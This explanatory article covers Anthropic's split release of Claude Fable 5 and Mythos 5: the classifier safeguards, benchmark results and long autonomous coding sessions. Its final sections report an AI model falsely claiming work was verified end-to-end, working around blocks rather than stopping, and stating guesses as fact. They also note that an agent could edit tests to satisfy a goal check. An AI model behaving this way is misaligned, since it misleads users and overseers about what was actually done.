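# Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5: Anthropic's June 2026 release of a Mythos-class model to the public

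## One model released in two forms

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two versions of a single large language model that the American company Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to a small number of organizations it had vetted. The two versions differ in their safeguards. When someone asks Fable 5 about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model usually answers instead. Vetted users of Mythos 5 get the full model's answers in the field they work in.

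Startup Intros (2026) describes Anthropic, founded in 2021 and based in San Francisco, as an AI safety and research company. Anthropic sells its Claude models in several tiers. Haiku is the smallest and cheapest, followed by Sonnet and then Opus, which was the most capable until April 2026, when Anthropic introduced a higher tier with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls models in this tier "Mythos-class". Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both belong to it, and Fable 5 was the first the public could use. At launch, the next model down was Claude Opus 4.8, which responds when Fable 5 is not allowed to answer.

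A token is the unit of text used to measure and bill the use of a model, about three quarters of an English word. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, the new model can take in up to 1 million tokens at a time (about 750,000 words) and write up to 128,000. An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a terminal or a web browser, using the result of each step to choose the next. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests of the model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's 319-page card for this release covers both versions.

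### The April preview and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners in the program of that name, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. All of them were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own code and in open-source code, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for this work.

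Anthropic held the model back because it was so good at breaking software. Over a few weeks, the company's staff had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of vulnerabilities that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, 16 years old, was in the video software FFmpeg, on a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also wrote many exploits, which use a flaw to carry out an attack. Anthropic reported that the model had found nearly all of the flaws without human steering.

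Anthropic attributed these abilities to general skill at coding and reasoning. If that is right, a developer can't easily build a model that programs well but can't hack, because finding a flaw to patch it is much the same work as finding one to exploit it. Fortune (2026) emphasized this dual use in its report on the announcement, and also cited an Axios story that Anthropic had privately warned top government officials about large-scale cyberattacks.

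Anthropic restricted the model to give defenders some months to repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. It expected other developers to reach the same level before long, and did not expect all of them to be careful. Willison (2026), an independent developer, supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, written on the day of the announcement. Anthropic wanted all its users to have Mythos-class models eventually, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards first on an Opus model, where a failure would do less damage.

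On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to the roughly 50 already in Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new organizations came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE, in *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

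Anthropic also wrote in the June 2 post, seven days before the general release, that such a release would need highly robust safeguards that the company and, to its knowledge, every other AI developer had "yet to develop".

### The same weights behind different safeguards

A language model's abilities reside in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model, with the same weights. Fable 5 is therefore as large and as well trained as Mythos 5, but the public can't use the model on certain topics.

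Classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read the traffic, decide whether Fable 5 may respond to a request. When one flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, some work on building frontier AI systems, and distillation.

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. Anthropic said in its launch post that it had previously identified large-scale attempts to distill Claude to train competing models in authoritarian countries. A successful copy could circulate without the original's safeguards. The classifiers also look for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to do what its safeguards forbid, for instance by disguising a request as fiction or breaking it into pieces that each look harmless. A universal jailbreak is a single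 method that works on most or all of the forbidden tasks.

Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions, and in those sessions the public got effectively the same performance as Mythos 5 users. Someone who works in security or virology all day would presumably trigger the classifiers far more often than someone who drafts contracts.

The shared weights are also why the system card reports some results for Mythos 5 and others for Fable 5. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 to learn what the model can do and Fable 5 to learn what the public would experience. Outside the blocked topics, a Mythos 5 score is a fair guide to Fable 5.

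At launch, access looked like this:

| Who | Version | Safeguards lifted | Start of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | Fable 5 | None | June 9, 2026 |
| Project Glasswing partners and other users of Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Cybersecurity | June 9, 2026 |
| Selected biology researchers | Mythos 5 | Biology and chemistry (cyber safeguards stay on) | Promised for the weeks after launch |

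The name Mythos 5 therefore covers more than one set of safeguards. A biologist with access could ask about the design of viral shells, but requests to write exploits would still be blocked. Anthropic's launch post describes the biologists' version in one passage as Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed, and in another as Mythos 5. Since the weights are identical, both descriptions refer to the same model.

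### Why a developer would split a release

The owner of a web server might ask a model to find a way into it so they can repair it, and a thief might ask in the same words. A classifier that reads only the request can hardly tell them apart, so a developer with a single version for everybody must either refuse the owner or help the thief. Vetting users lets the developer learn who is asking. Once the people with the strongest legitimate need have access to a separate version, the developer can block a broader range of requests in the public one without shutting those people out.

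Broad blocking also made an early release possible, which may reconcile Anthropic's statements of June 2 and June 9. On June 2, the company said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. On June 9, it claimed its safeguards were strong but conceded they were imprecise. It said it had tuned the classifiers to be stricter than ideal, so harmless requests would sometimes trigger them, and most biology and chemistry questions would go to Opus 4.8 for the time being. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research and labs, told Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable 5 would block some legitimate security work.

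That is a charitable reading. The launch post mentions the position from April but not the one from the week before. Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic took less than three months to go from treating every existing safeguard as insufficient to selling a public version.

In its article on "kingmakers", Axios argued that selective access also lets Anthropic and its rival OpenAI earn revenue from dangerous hacking abilities while keeping them among defenders. Both companies were considering a stock market listing at the time. OpenAI was already running a similar system, giving security researchers it had vetted a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. The objection is that selective access gives two AI companies power over security firms, since they now help decide which firms get the best tools. Organizations had spent two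 months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and a firm without access may be unable to match the research or products of a competitor that has it. This doesn't show that the split was a pretext, since the danger and the commercial interest can both be real, but it does mean that outsiders should scrutinize how the companies choose whom to trust.

The split release and its vetting protect against misuse by customers, but protection against theft has to come from Anthropic's own security. Anyone who stole the weights would have the model without its classifiers. In the system card's discussion of biological weapons, Anthropic judged that a highly sophisticated and well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of getting access to the unguarded model, though it did not think such states were making this a priority.

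### The US government's role and the widening of access

By its own account, Anthropic consulted the US government at each stage. In April it reported ongoing discussions with officials about what Mythos Preview could do in attack and defense. The June 2 expansion followed several weeks of work with the government, the security industry and existing partners. CyberScoop reported that the Trump administration signed a scaled-back executive order on AI security within hours of that expansion. A week later Anthropic described the deployment of Mythos 5 as a collaboration with the government and promised to add more users "in consultation" with the government.

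It is hard to tell how much influence the consultation had, because the launch post does not describe what officials reviewed or whether they could refuse a partner. Officials did have other powers, and an export control directive took both models offline three days after the launch.

Anthropic began to widen access again over the summer. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published on August 21, it argued that the risk is greatest when users can prompt the model directly and try to steer it. Users who receive only a product of the model's work, such as a patch or a security alert, have much less room to misuse it. Anthropic therefore moved Claude Security, its tool for scanning customers' code, onto Mythos 5 for business customers on its Enterprise plans. The tool lists flaws with suggested repairs, and a human must approve every patch.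 Anthropic was also working with security vendors to run Mythos 5 in the background of their products, so that a hospital's security team, for example, could benefit from the model without having an account that would let anyone ask it for an exploit.

Direct access widened on October 6, by which time Mythos 5.1 had replaced Mythos 5. Anthropic already had a scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, that relaxed the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models for security professionals. It now extended the scheme to Mythos models from 5.1 onward and divided it into tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page explains in detail:

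- Defense Access covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and confirming that a reported vulnerability is real. Individuals can apply as well as organizations, with a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access is for organizations whose staff attack systems with the owner's permission, and it extends to writing exploits. Up to 75 people in an organization can have it.
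- Specialized Access is for authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and the infrastructure for transfers between banks. The limit is 25 people, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. Members of Project Glasswing move into this tier.

Every tier prohibits some uses, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Even so, access widened considerably after April, when the first Mythos-class model went to about 50 organizations. Six months later, a freelance bug hunter could fill in a form and hope for an answer by the end of the week, though for a narrower range of work.

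Access for biology followed a similar course on a smaller scale. The Free Press Journal reported that by September researchers could apply for Mythos 5.1 through a Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed in coordination with the US government.

### Timeline

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, and launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 11 it revised the system card, mainly because it had changed Fable 5 to fall back to an Opus model for requests about frontier AI development. It suspended access to both models on June 12 under the export control directive, and the US government lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5.1 came out on September 1 together with Mythos 5.1, which stayed with vetted partners (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 replaced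 them on November 9. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same design as in June, with one underlying model and two levels of safeguards. Fable 5's test scores date from June 2026, and the model is now two versions old.

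## Benchmark results against GPT-5.5 and other models

A benchmark compares models on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of grading. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its main competitors were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on April 23, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's launch post called Fable 5 state-of-the-art on "nearly all tested benchmarks". The scores in the system card mostly support this claim, but the size of the lead varies a lot. Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 by 21 percentage points in one programming test and by less than one point in another.

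### The launch scores

The table gives the main results from Anthropic's system card, in percent unless marked otherwise. A dash means the card has no score for that model. The last column names any model in the card that did better than Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Ahead of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.2 | 58.6 | None |
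| FrontierCode, Diamond subset (programming) | – | 29.3 | 13.4 | 5.7 | None |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 | 83.4 | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 59.0 | – | 49.8 | 41.4 | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.5 | – | 57.9 | 52.2 | Mythos Preview (64.7) |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 | 78.7 | Mythos Preview (85.4) |
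| GDPval-AA (office work, Elo rating) | – | 1932 | 1890 | 1769 | None |
| ArxivMath (mathematics) | 78.5 | – | 71.8 | 71.5 | None |
| CritPt (physics) | 28.6 | – | 20.9 | 27.1 | None |
| Finance Agent v2 | – | 56.3 | 53.9 | 51.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Vending-Bench 2 (final balance) | – | $5,680 | $5,787 | – | Opus 4.8 |

The biggest leads are in programming. Mythos 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, and Fable 5 scored 80%. The benchmark's tasks come from actively maintained software projects and tend to require changes to several files. FrontierCode, which the coding company Cognition created, has 150 tasks based on real changes to open-source projects. The model gets a copy of the project and a description of one problem, then works alone until it submits a fix. Hidden tests check whether the fix works, and other checks cover whether the model added the required tests and avoided prohibited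 ways of writing the code.

On the Diamond subset of FrontierCode, Fable 5 scored more than twice as high as Opus 4.8 and five times as high as GPT-5.5, but it still failed about 70% of the tasks. Its lead was smaller on the Main subset, where every model does better. There, Fable 5 scored 46.3%, Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 25.5%. The larger lead on Diamond fits Anthropic's statement that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the task. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a model completes 89 tasks by typing commands into a terminal, Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by only 0.9 points.

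Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, some of them with images. Mythos 5 got 59% right unaided and 64.5% when it could search the web and run code. To keep Mythos 5 from looking up the answers, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam. Anthropic also had another Claude model read the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if Mythos 5 had found it on such a site.

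In OSWorld-Verified, a model operates a live Linux desktop by mouse and keyboard, for instance to edit a document or manage files, and has at most 100 steps per task. GDPval-AA tests office work through 220 tasks from 44 occupations, in which models produce documents, slides, diagrams and spreadsheets. Graders compare two models' work without knowing which model produced which. Artificial Analysis (2026), the testing firm that runs the benchmark, converts these verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Fable 5's 163-point lead over GPT-5.5 corresponds to winning about 72% of comparisons. Against Opus 4.8, it won 56%.

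Mythos 5 led GPT-5.5 by seven points on ArxivMath, which takes its questions from recent research papers. Anthropic used the questions from March and April 2026 because the model could not have seen them in training. The lead was only 1.5 points on CritPt, a set of 70 physics problems, each about the size of an entry-level research project. On RiemannBench, which has just 25 mathematics research problems, Mythos 5 scored 55% and Opus 4.8 scored 34%. School competitions are now too easy to separate these models. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Mythos 5 scored 99.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 96.7%.

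One of the widest gaps is in handling very long inputs. In GraphWalks, the model has to trace links from a given starting point through a network of linked items in its input. When the network took up 1 million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 79.4% on the harder version of the task and GPT-5.5 scored 45.4%.

Some low scores come from strict grading. The Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal AI company Harvey, gives a model a folder of client documents and a short request like one a partner might send an associate. The model passes a task only if it meets every criterion, and there are typically more than 50. Mythos 5 met 92% of the criteria but passed only 16.9% of the tasks. On a separate set of tasks that Harvey keeps private, Fable 5 passed 13.3% and GPT-5.5 passed 2.1%. A lawyer would still have to check nearly everything, though most of each document would be right.

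Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came second in four rows of the table. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was ahead by 0.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and by 0.4 on OSWorld-Verified, where 0.4 points equals one or two of the 361 tasks. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash beat Fable 5 on Finance Agent, which tests research in public companies' filings. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. Fable 5 ended its best run with about $107 less than Opus 4.8.

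### How Anthropic produced the scores

Anthropic left fallback on for the Fable 5 tests, so a Fable 5 score measures the combination of models that a customer would get. The card often has a score for only one version, so readers can't tell how much the safeguards lower the score on Humanity's Last Exam, for example.

The models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. More effort usually raises both the score and the cost. Anthropic's standard was to test Mythos 5 at maximum effort and average five trials, but it used high effort for Terminal-Bench and "xhigh" for FrontierCode. For Vending-Bench, it tested every effort level and reported the best result. Users who choose a lower setting to save money will probably get weaker results than the table shows, although Fable 5 at medium effort still beat every other model at any effort on FrontierCode.

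Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, passes back the results and sets the limits. Anthropic changed its harness for Terminal-Bench because the old one ran out of time 2.7 times as often. With the new harness, GPT-5.5 scored 81% when the benchmark's maintainers ran it and 83% when Anthropic did. With Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, it scored 83.4%. Anthropic's table uses the highest of these scores, which was fair to OpenAI. GPT-5.5's score varied with the harness and testing setup by more than Fable 5's lead, so the test can't show which model is better at this work.

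The testing method made a bigger difference on OfficeQA Pro, a set of questions about old US Treasury bulletins. Anthropic gave the models the documents as extracted text, and Mythos 5 scored 67.1% against 66.2% for Opus 4.8. Databricks, the data company behind the benchmark, had the models read the pages as images, and Fable 5 scored 57.9% against 48.1% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's summary table includes only the Databricks result, a lead of almost ten points, compared with less than one point in Anthropic's own test. The improvement on this test probably comes more from reading images than from working with the figures.

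Using several copies of a model also raises its score. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, one copy of Mythos 5 scored 88%. When a lead copy could delegate work to others, the score rose to 93.3%, though this used far more tokens.

Most of the figures for other companies' models come from those companies' own reports or from public leaderboards, so the test harnesses differ. That alone is unlikely to explain a 21-point gap on SWE-bench Pro, but it could easily explain a gap of one or two points. Outside organizations, including Databricks, Harvey, the automation company Zapier and the maker of the code editor Cursor, ran several of the Fable 5 tests. Their involvement makes the results more credible, but the results are not always easy to repeat. When Anthropic ran GDP.pdf, a test of reading dense professional documents, it got lower scores than the data company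 Surge AI had reported.

Anthropic has corrected the card twice. On June 11 it changed "Mythos" to "Fable" in mislabeled charts for FrontierCode, CursorBench and AutomationBench. It also changed the effort level listed for the best Vending-Bench result from "max" to "high". On June 25 it corrected its description of how it had graded BenchCAD, a test in which a model writes code to recreate a 3D part. The changelog lists no changes to benchmark scores.

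### How fallback lowers a Fable 5 score

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the clearest example because the card has scores for Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 at the same effort. Anthropic ran each of the 89 tasks five times, for 445 trials per model. Mythos 5 averaged 88.0%, Fable 5 averaged 84.3% and Opus 4.8 averaged 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, about 93 of them, a classifier stopped the model and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Although this happened in only a fifth of the trials, Fable 5 lost 3.7 of the 5.3 points separating Mythos 5 from Opus 4.8.

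That gap is larger than simple mixing would predict. If the blocked trials had been typical of the whole test, the expected score would be 0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7, or about 86.9%. If the other trials went as well as they did for Mythos 5, the blocked trials must have averaged only about 70% to bring the overall score down to 84.3%. The blocked tasks may have been harder than the others. Opus 4.8 also had to take over work that another model had begun, which can be harder than starting fresh. Some of the gap may be chance, since a score based on 445 trials can easily vary by a point or two.

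Fallback has little effect on Fable 5's scores on tasks outside the blocked topics. Fable 5 trailed Mythos 5 by 0.3 points on SWE-bench Pro and matched it on OSWorld-Verified. Anthropic published no Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the cyber classifiers block that kind of task.

Testers using Anthropic's API must also choose whether to turn on fallback, because without it a blocked request gets a refusal. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Vals AI measured 93.18% for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. When the firm counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. Its score on the firm's overall index fell only from 75.14% to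 74.92%.

The later Fable 5.1 had the same problem on a smaller scale. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model's Terminal-Bench score falls from 85.02% to 79.03% if the 23 of 267 runs that used fallback are counted as failures.

### Independent measurements

Anthropic gave Artificial Analysis access to Fable 5 before the launch. On June 9, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it first on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks, with a score of 64.9. GPT-5.5 was about five points behind. Fable 5 had the highest score on five of the ten benchmarks, which is fewer than "nearly all".

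Artificial Analysis measured Fable 5 at 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, six points below Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5 without tools. Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions in Fable 5's place, which accounts for some of the difference. But Opus 4.8 by itself also scored lower in the firm's test than in Anthropic's, so much of the difference probably comes from how the two companies ran the exam. They found fairly similar gaps between the models, with Fable 5 more than seven points ahead of Opus 4.8 in Artificial Analysis's test and Mythos 5 about nine points ahead in Anthropic's.

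Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports separate tests, run with fallback on. Fable 5 scored 95% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark related to SWE-bench Pro but easier, which is the same score Anthropic reported. It scored 80.52% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, almost four points below Anthropic's result, but this was still the best score Vals AI had recorded. Vals AI also ranked it first in every coding benchmark for which it had a Fable 5 score. These results are stronger evidence for Anthropic's programming claims than the card alone, because one firm tested all the models it ranked.

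The most striking outside result is in mathematics. On June 12, the research group Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that Fable 5 led the group's FrontierMath benchmark, solving 87% of the problems in the first three tiers and 88% in Tier 4, the hardest. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4 in the same setup, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Tier 4 has only 41 private problems, so the gap is about five problems.

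OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems. If that helped any model, it would have been GPT-5.5, which makes Fable 5's lead more convincing. The scores come from a new version of the benchmark, published that same day, in which Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Model rankings stayed similar after the revision, but all scores rose, so these scores are not comparable with older ones.

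OpenAI is much closer on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. In June, ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 ranked first with 161, one point above GPT-5.5 Pro, and that Anthropic had last led the index in 2024. In Epoch AI's September 1 data, Fable 5 scored 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, with 90% confidence intervals of 159.3 to 165.8 and 159.0 to 164.9, so the scores don't establish which model is more capable. The standard GPT-5.5 scored 158.7. Anthropic's summary table compares Fable 5 only with the standard version, which makes OpenAI look further behind than it was.

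GPT-5.5 beat Fable 5 on at least one independent test, Agents' Last Exam, which sets long tasks with checkable results. The safeguards blocked Fable 5 on about 35% of the tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.0% of the tasks with Opus 4.8 as its fallback, while GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. Fallback was only part of the reason, since GPT-5.5 also led by 23.8% to 22.8% on the tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself.

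The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of abstract reasoning puzzles, refused to test Fable 5 on its private questions because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days. Outside testers could not examine Mythos 5 the way they could examine Fable 5.

### The frontier since June

Newer models have overtaken Fable 5. On September 1, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Fable 5.1 at 66 on its Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5 (released in July) at 63, Fable 5 at 62, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 61. Later that month OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to Latent Space. Fable 5 had led that tier in June with 88%.

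Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November, are now the strongest public models. In its November 11 newsletter, Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 a record 174 on the Capabilities Index, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra. On November 17, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on its own index the same day. The firm scored Fable 5.2 at 65 in November.

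That 65 is on a different scale from Fable 5's 64.9 in June, so the similar scores don't mean there was no progress. Fable 5's own score had fallen to 62 by September, presumably because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in the index. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* page has since listed Fable 5.1 at 50, down from 66 at launch.

The Capabilities Index is a better guide to the pace of change, although its scores also shift a little as new data come in. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and Fable 5 was almost exactly on that trend line. The line reaches about 168 when extended to November 9, and Fable 5.2 scored about six points higher.

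## Long autonomous coding and AI research work

At launch, Anthropic claimed that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could work autonomously for longer than any earlier Claude model. Programmers usually give Claude this kind of work through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent software. Anthropic also tracks this ability because a model that could do AI research without people might speed up AI development dangerously. The company's scaling policy sets a threshold for this, and Anthropic had to judge whether Mythos 5 had crossed it.

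### How a model works for hours in Claude Code

A language model only writes text, so it needs other software to act on a computer. In Claude Code, the model writes a request to use a tool, such as one that opens a file or runs a command. Claude Code carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation, which the model reads before choosing the next step. When the model stops requesting tools, its turn ends and control returns to the user. *Loop engineering*, by Anthropic's Claude Code team, uses the word "loop" for an agent that repeats cycles of work until it meets a stop condition. In the simplest kind of loop, Claude judges when the task is complete.

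For a large job, the user can ask for a plan and correct it before the model changes any files. The model can then do each step itself or start subagents, which are separate Claude instances that take on parts of the job and report back. Subagents can work in parallel, and they save space in the main conversation because the main model reads their reports rather than every file they opened.

In a session that lasts for hours, the conversation can approach the limit of what the model can take in. Claude Code then condenses the older parts, and details can get lost. A new session normally starts without the earlier conversation. Memory files make up for some of this by letting Claude reuse instructions and lessons from notes that it writes during a session or reads at the start of one.

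The model should check its work before handing it over, usually by running the code and its tests. It may then open a pull request, a proposed change that others review before it joins the shared codebase.

Anthropic's system card describes several sessions meant to be typical, chosen because an automated grader had scored them near the median for value. In one, an engineer asked Claude Code to translate a set of safety test prompts into six languages. The script failed because an access key no longer worked. Claude found the cause, walked the engineer through a fix and ran the translation. It then wrote a pull request, updated the documentation and responded to comments from an automated reviewer.

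The session mostly succeeded, but Claude overwrote a change that another Claude session had just made to the same branch. It also described the pull request as verified by that night's run, although the code had changed since then. The engineer had to press Claude to run the final version from start to finish.

In a typical Claude Code session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude also did more work per instruction for users with more expertise in the relevant field. The sessions predate Fable 5, so this division may have changed.

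### The goal command

Claude Code normally waits for a new prompt after each turn, but users can have it start the next turn by itself with the `/goal` command. They type `/goal` followed by a condition of up to 4,000 characters, such as "all tests in test/auth pass", and Claude begins immediately. In its current documentation, Anthropic advises users to specify a measurable end state, how Claude should prove it has reached that state, and anything that must not change along the way. Users can also set a limit, such as 20 turns.

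After each turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a second model, which is smaller and faster. This evaluator returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

- If it judges that Claude has not yet met the condition, Claude starts another turn and uses the reason as guidance.
- If it judges that Claude has met the condition, Claude Code clears the goal and records a success.
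- If it judges the condition impossible to satisfy, Claude Code clears the goal and records a failure.

When subagents or background commands are still running, Claude Code delays the evaluation until a turn ends with none running. If the wait reaches 30 minutes, Claude Code prompts Claude to check the running tasks and fix or stop any that are stuck.

The loop can also stop without a verdict. Users can clear the goal at any time, and Claude Code clears it after an error that only the user can fix, such as an empty credit balance. The loop pauses at a usage limit. If Claude keeps replying to the evaluator for several turns without using tools, Claude Code returns control to the user and leaves the goal in place.

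The goal command gives Claude no extra permissions. In manual mode, Claude still has to ask before using any tool the user's settings don't already allow, so an overnight run could stall on its first unapproved command. For unattended work, users have to turn on auto mode, which approves tool calls without asking.

The main weakness is that the evaluator can't run commands or open files, so it can only use what appears in the conversation. It can check the output of tests Claude has run, but it can't verify a bare statement that the tests passed. A badly worded condition is another risk. An agent told only to make the tests pass could edit the tests, which is presumably why Anthropic's sample constraint is that no other test file may change. If the user sets no limit, a run that makes slow progress can also use a lot of tokens.

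### Evidence from customers and games

The payments company Stripe, which had early access, used Fable 5 to complete a migration in a 50-million-line Ruby codebase in one day. Stripe estimated that a whole team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand.

A migration applies the same kind of change in thousands of places, and a program can often check each one automatically. Migrations therefore suit agents well, but they are less typical of programming in general than the headline suggests. Anthropic's launch post gave Stripe's result but not the team size, the error count or the time engineers spent reviewing the changes. The two months are an estimate, and large companies often script migrations instead of doing them by hand. Even if the saving was several times smaller, it would still be large. But Anthropic chose which customer reports to publish, so customers with disappointing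 results were unlikely to appear.

Independent test results on long tasks are more mixed. Fable 5 led Vals AI's coding benchmarks but scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam.

Anthropic also had Fable 5 play the video game Pokémon FireRed from start to finish, which takes people dozens of hours. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with extra tools, but Fable 5 used only screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or data from inside the game. The demonstration is good evidence of improved vision and persistence. It is weaker evidence of planning in unfamiliar situations, because FireRed came out in 2004 and the model's training data probably included walkthroughs.

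In Slay the Spire, the player builds a deck of cards while fighting a series of battles, and usually has to start over many times. Anthropic let Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 keep notes in files that carried over from one attempt to the next. The notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as they improved Opus 4.8's, and Fable 5 reached the final act three times as often. Without the scores or the number of games, we can't tell how well either model played. If Opus 4.8 rarely reached the final act, Fable 5 may have reached it rarely too. The comparison suggests that Fable 5 writes more useful notes or makes better use of them, which would help in any job too long for one session.

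Mythos 5's longest published run was more than a week of largely autonomous genomics work, with only high-level input from people. It assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species, then designed and trained a machine learning model to recognize cells that do the same job in distantly related animals. Anthropic reported that this model outperformed a recent one published in *Science* and was 100 times smaller. Designing and training a model is close to AI research, but this is a single success that Anthropic selected.

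### Failures in 886 internal uses

The system card contains better evidence on everyday reliability. Anthropic sampled 886 internal uses of a nearly final version of the model and had Claude search the transcripts for clear problems that seemed fixable, and for mistakes a competent employee wouldn't make. It then grouped similar problems.

In 41 of the uses (4.6%), Claude stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16 (1.8%), it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't, and in nine (1.0%) it worked around a block instead of stopping. It ignored an explicit instruction or a required step in four uses and invented details in three.

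Even at these low rates, the risk grows with the number of sessions. If each session had an independent 1.8% chance of falsely reporting that work was finished, a user who ran 50 sessions would have about a 60% chance of getting at least one false report. The true rates may also be higher, because when Claude falsely claims to have tested something and nobody checks, the transcript can look the same as an honest one.

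The clearest example of a false report involved a workflow that produced a revenue report. A user asked Claude to rebuild the workflow after some changes. Claude ran static checks, which inspect code without running it. It also checked that the workflow's steps connected properly, simulated the list of actions the workflow was allowed to take, and looked for mismatched data types. All of these checks passed.

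Claude was also supposed to run the workflow, which was the only way to confirm that it worked. It skipped this step and told the user that the change was "verified end-to-end". The user ran the workflow immediately, and it failed. Claude then admitted that it had relied on offline checks and that a real run would have caught the error.

The user lost little time because trying the report was the obvious next step. In an unattended session, the mistake could have lasted much longer. If the user had set a goal that the report be "rebuilt and verified", the evaluator might have ended the loop after several successful checks and a confident summary. A condition requiring the output of a completed run would have been much harder to satisfy by mistake.

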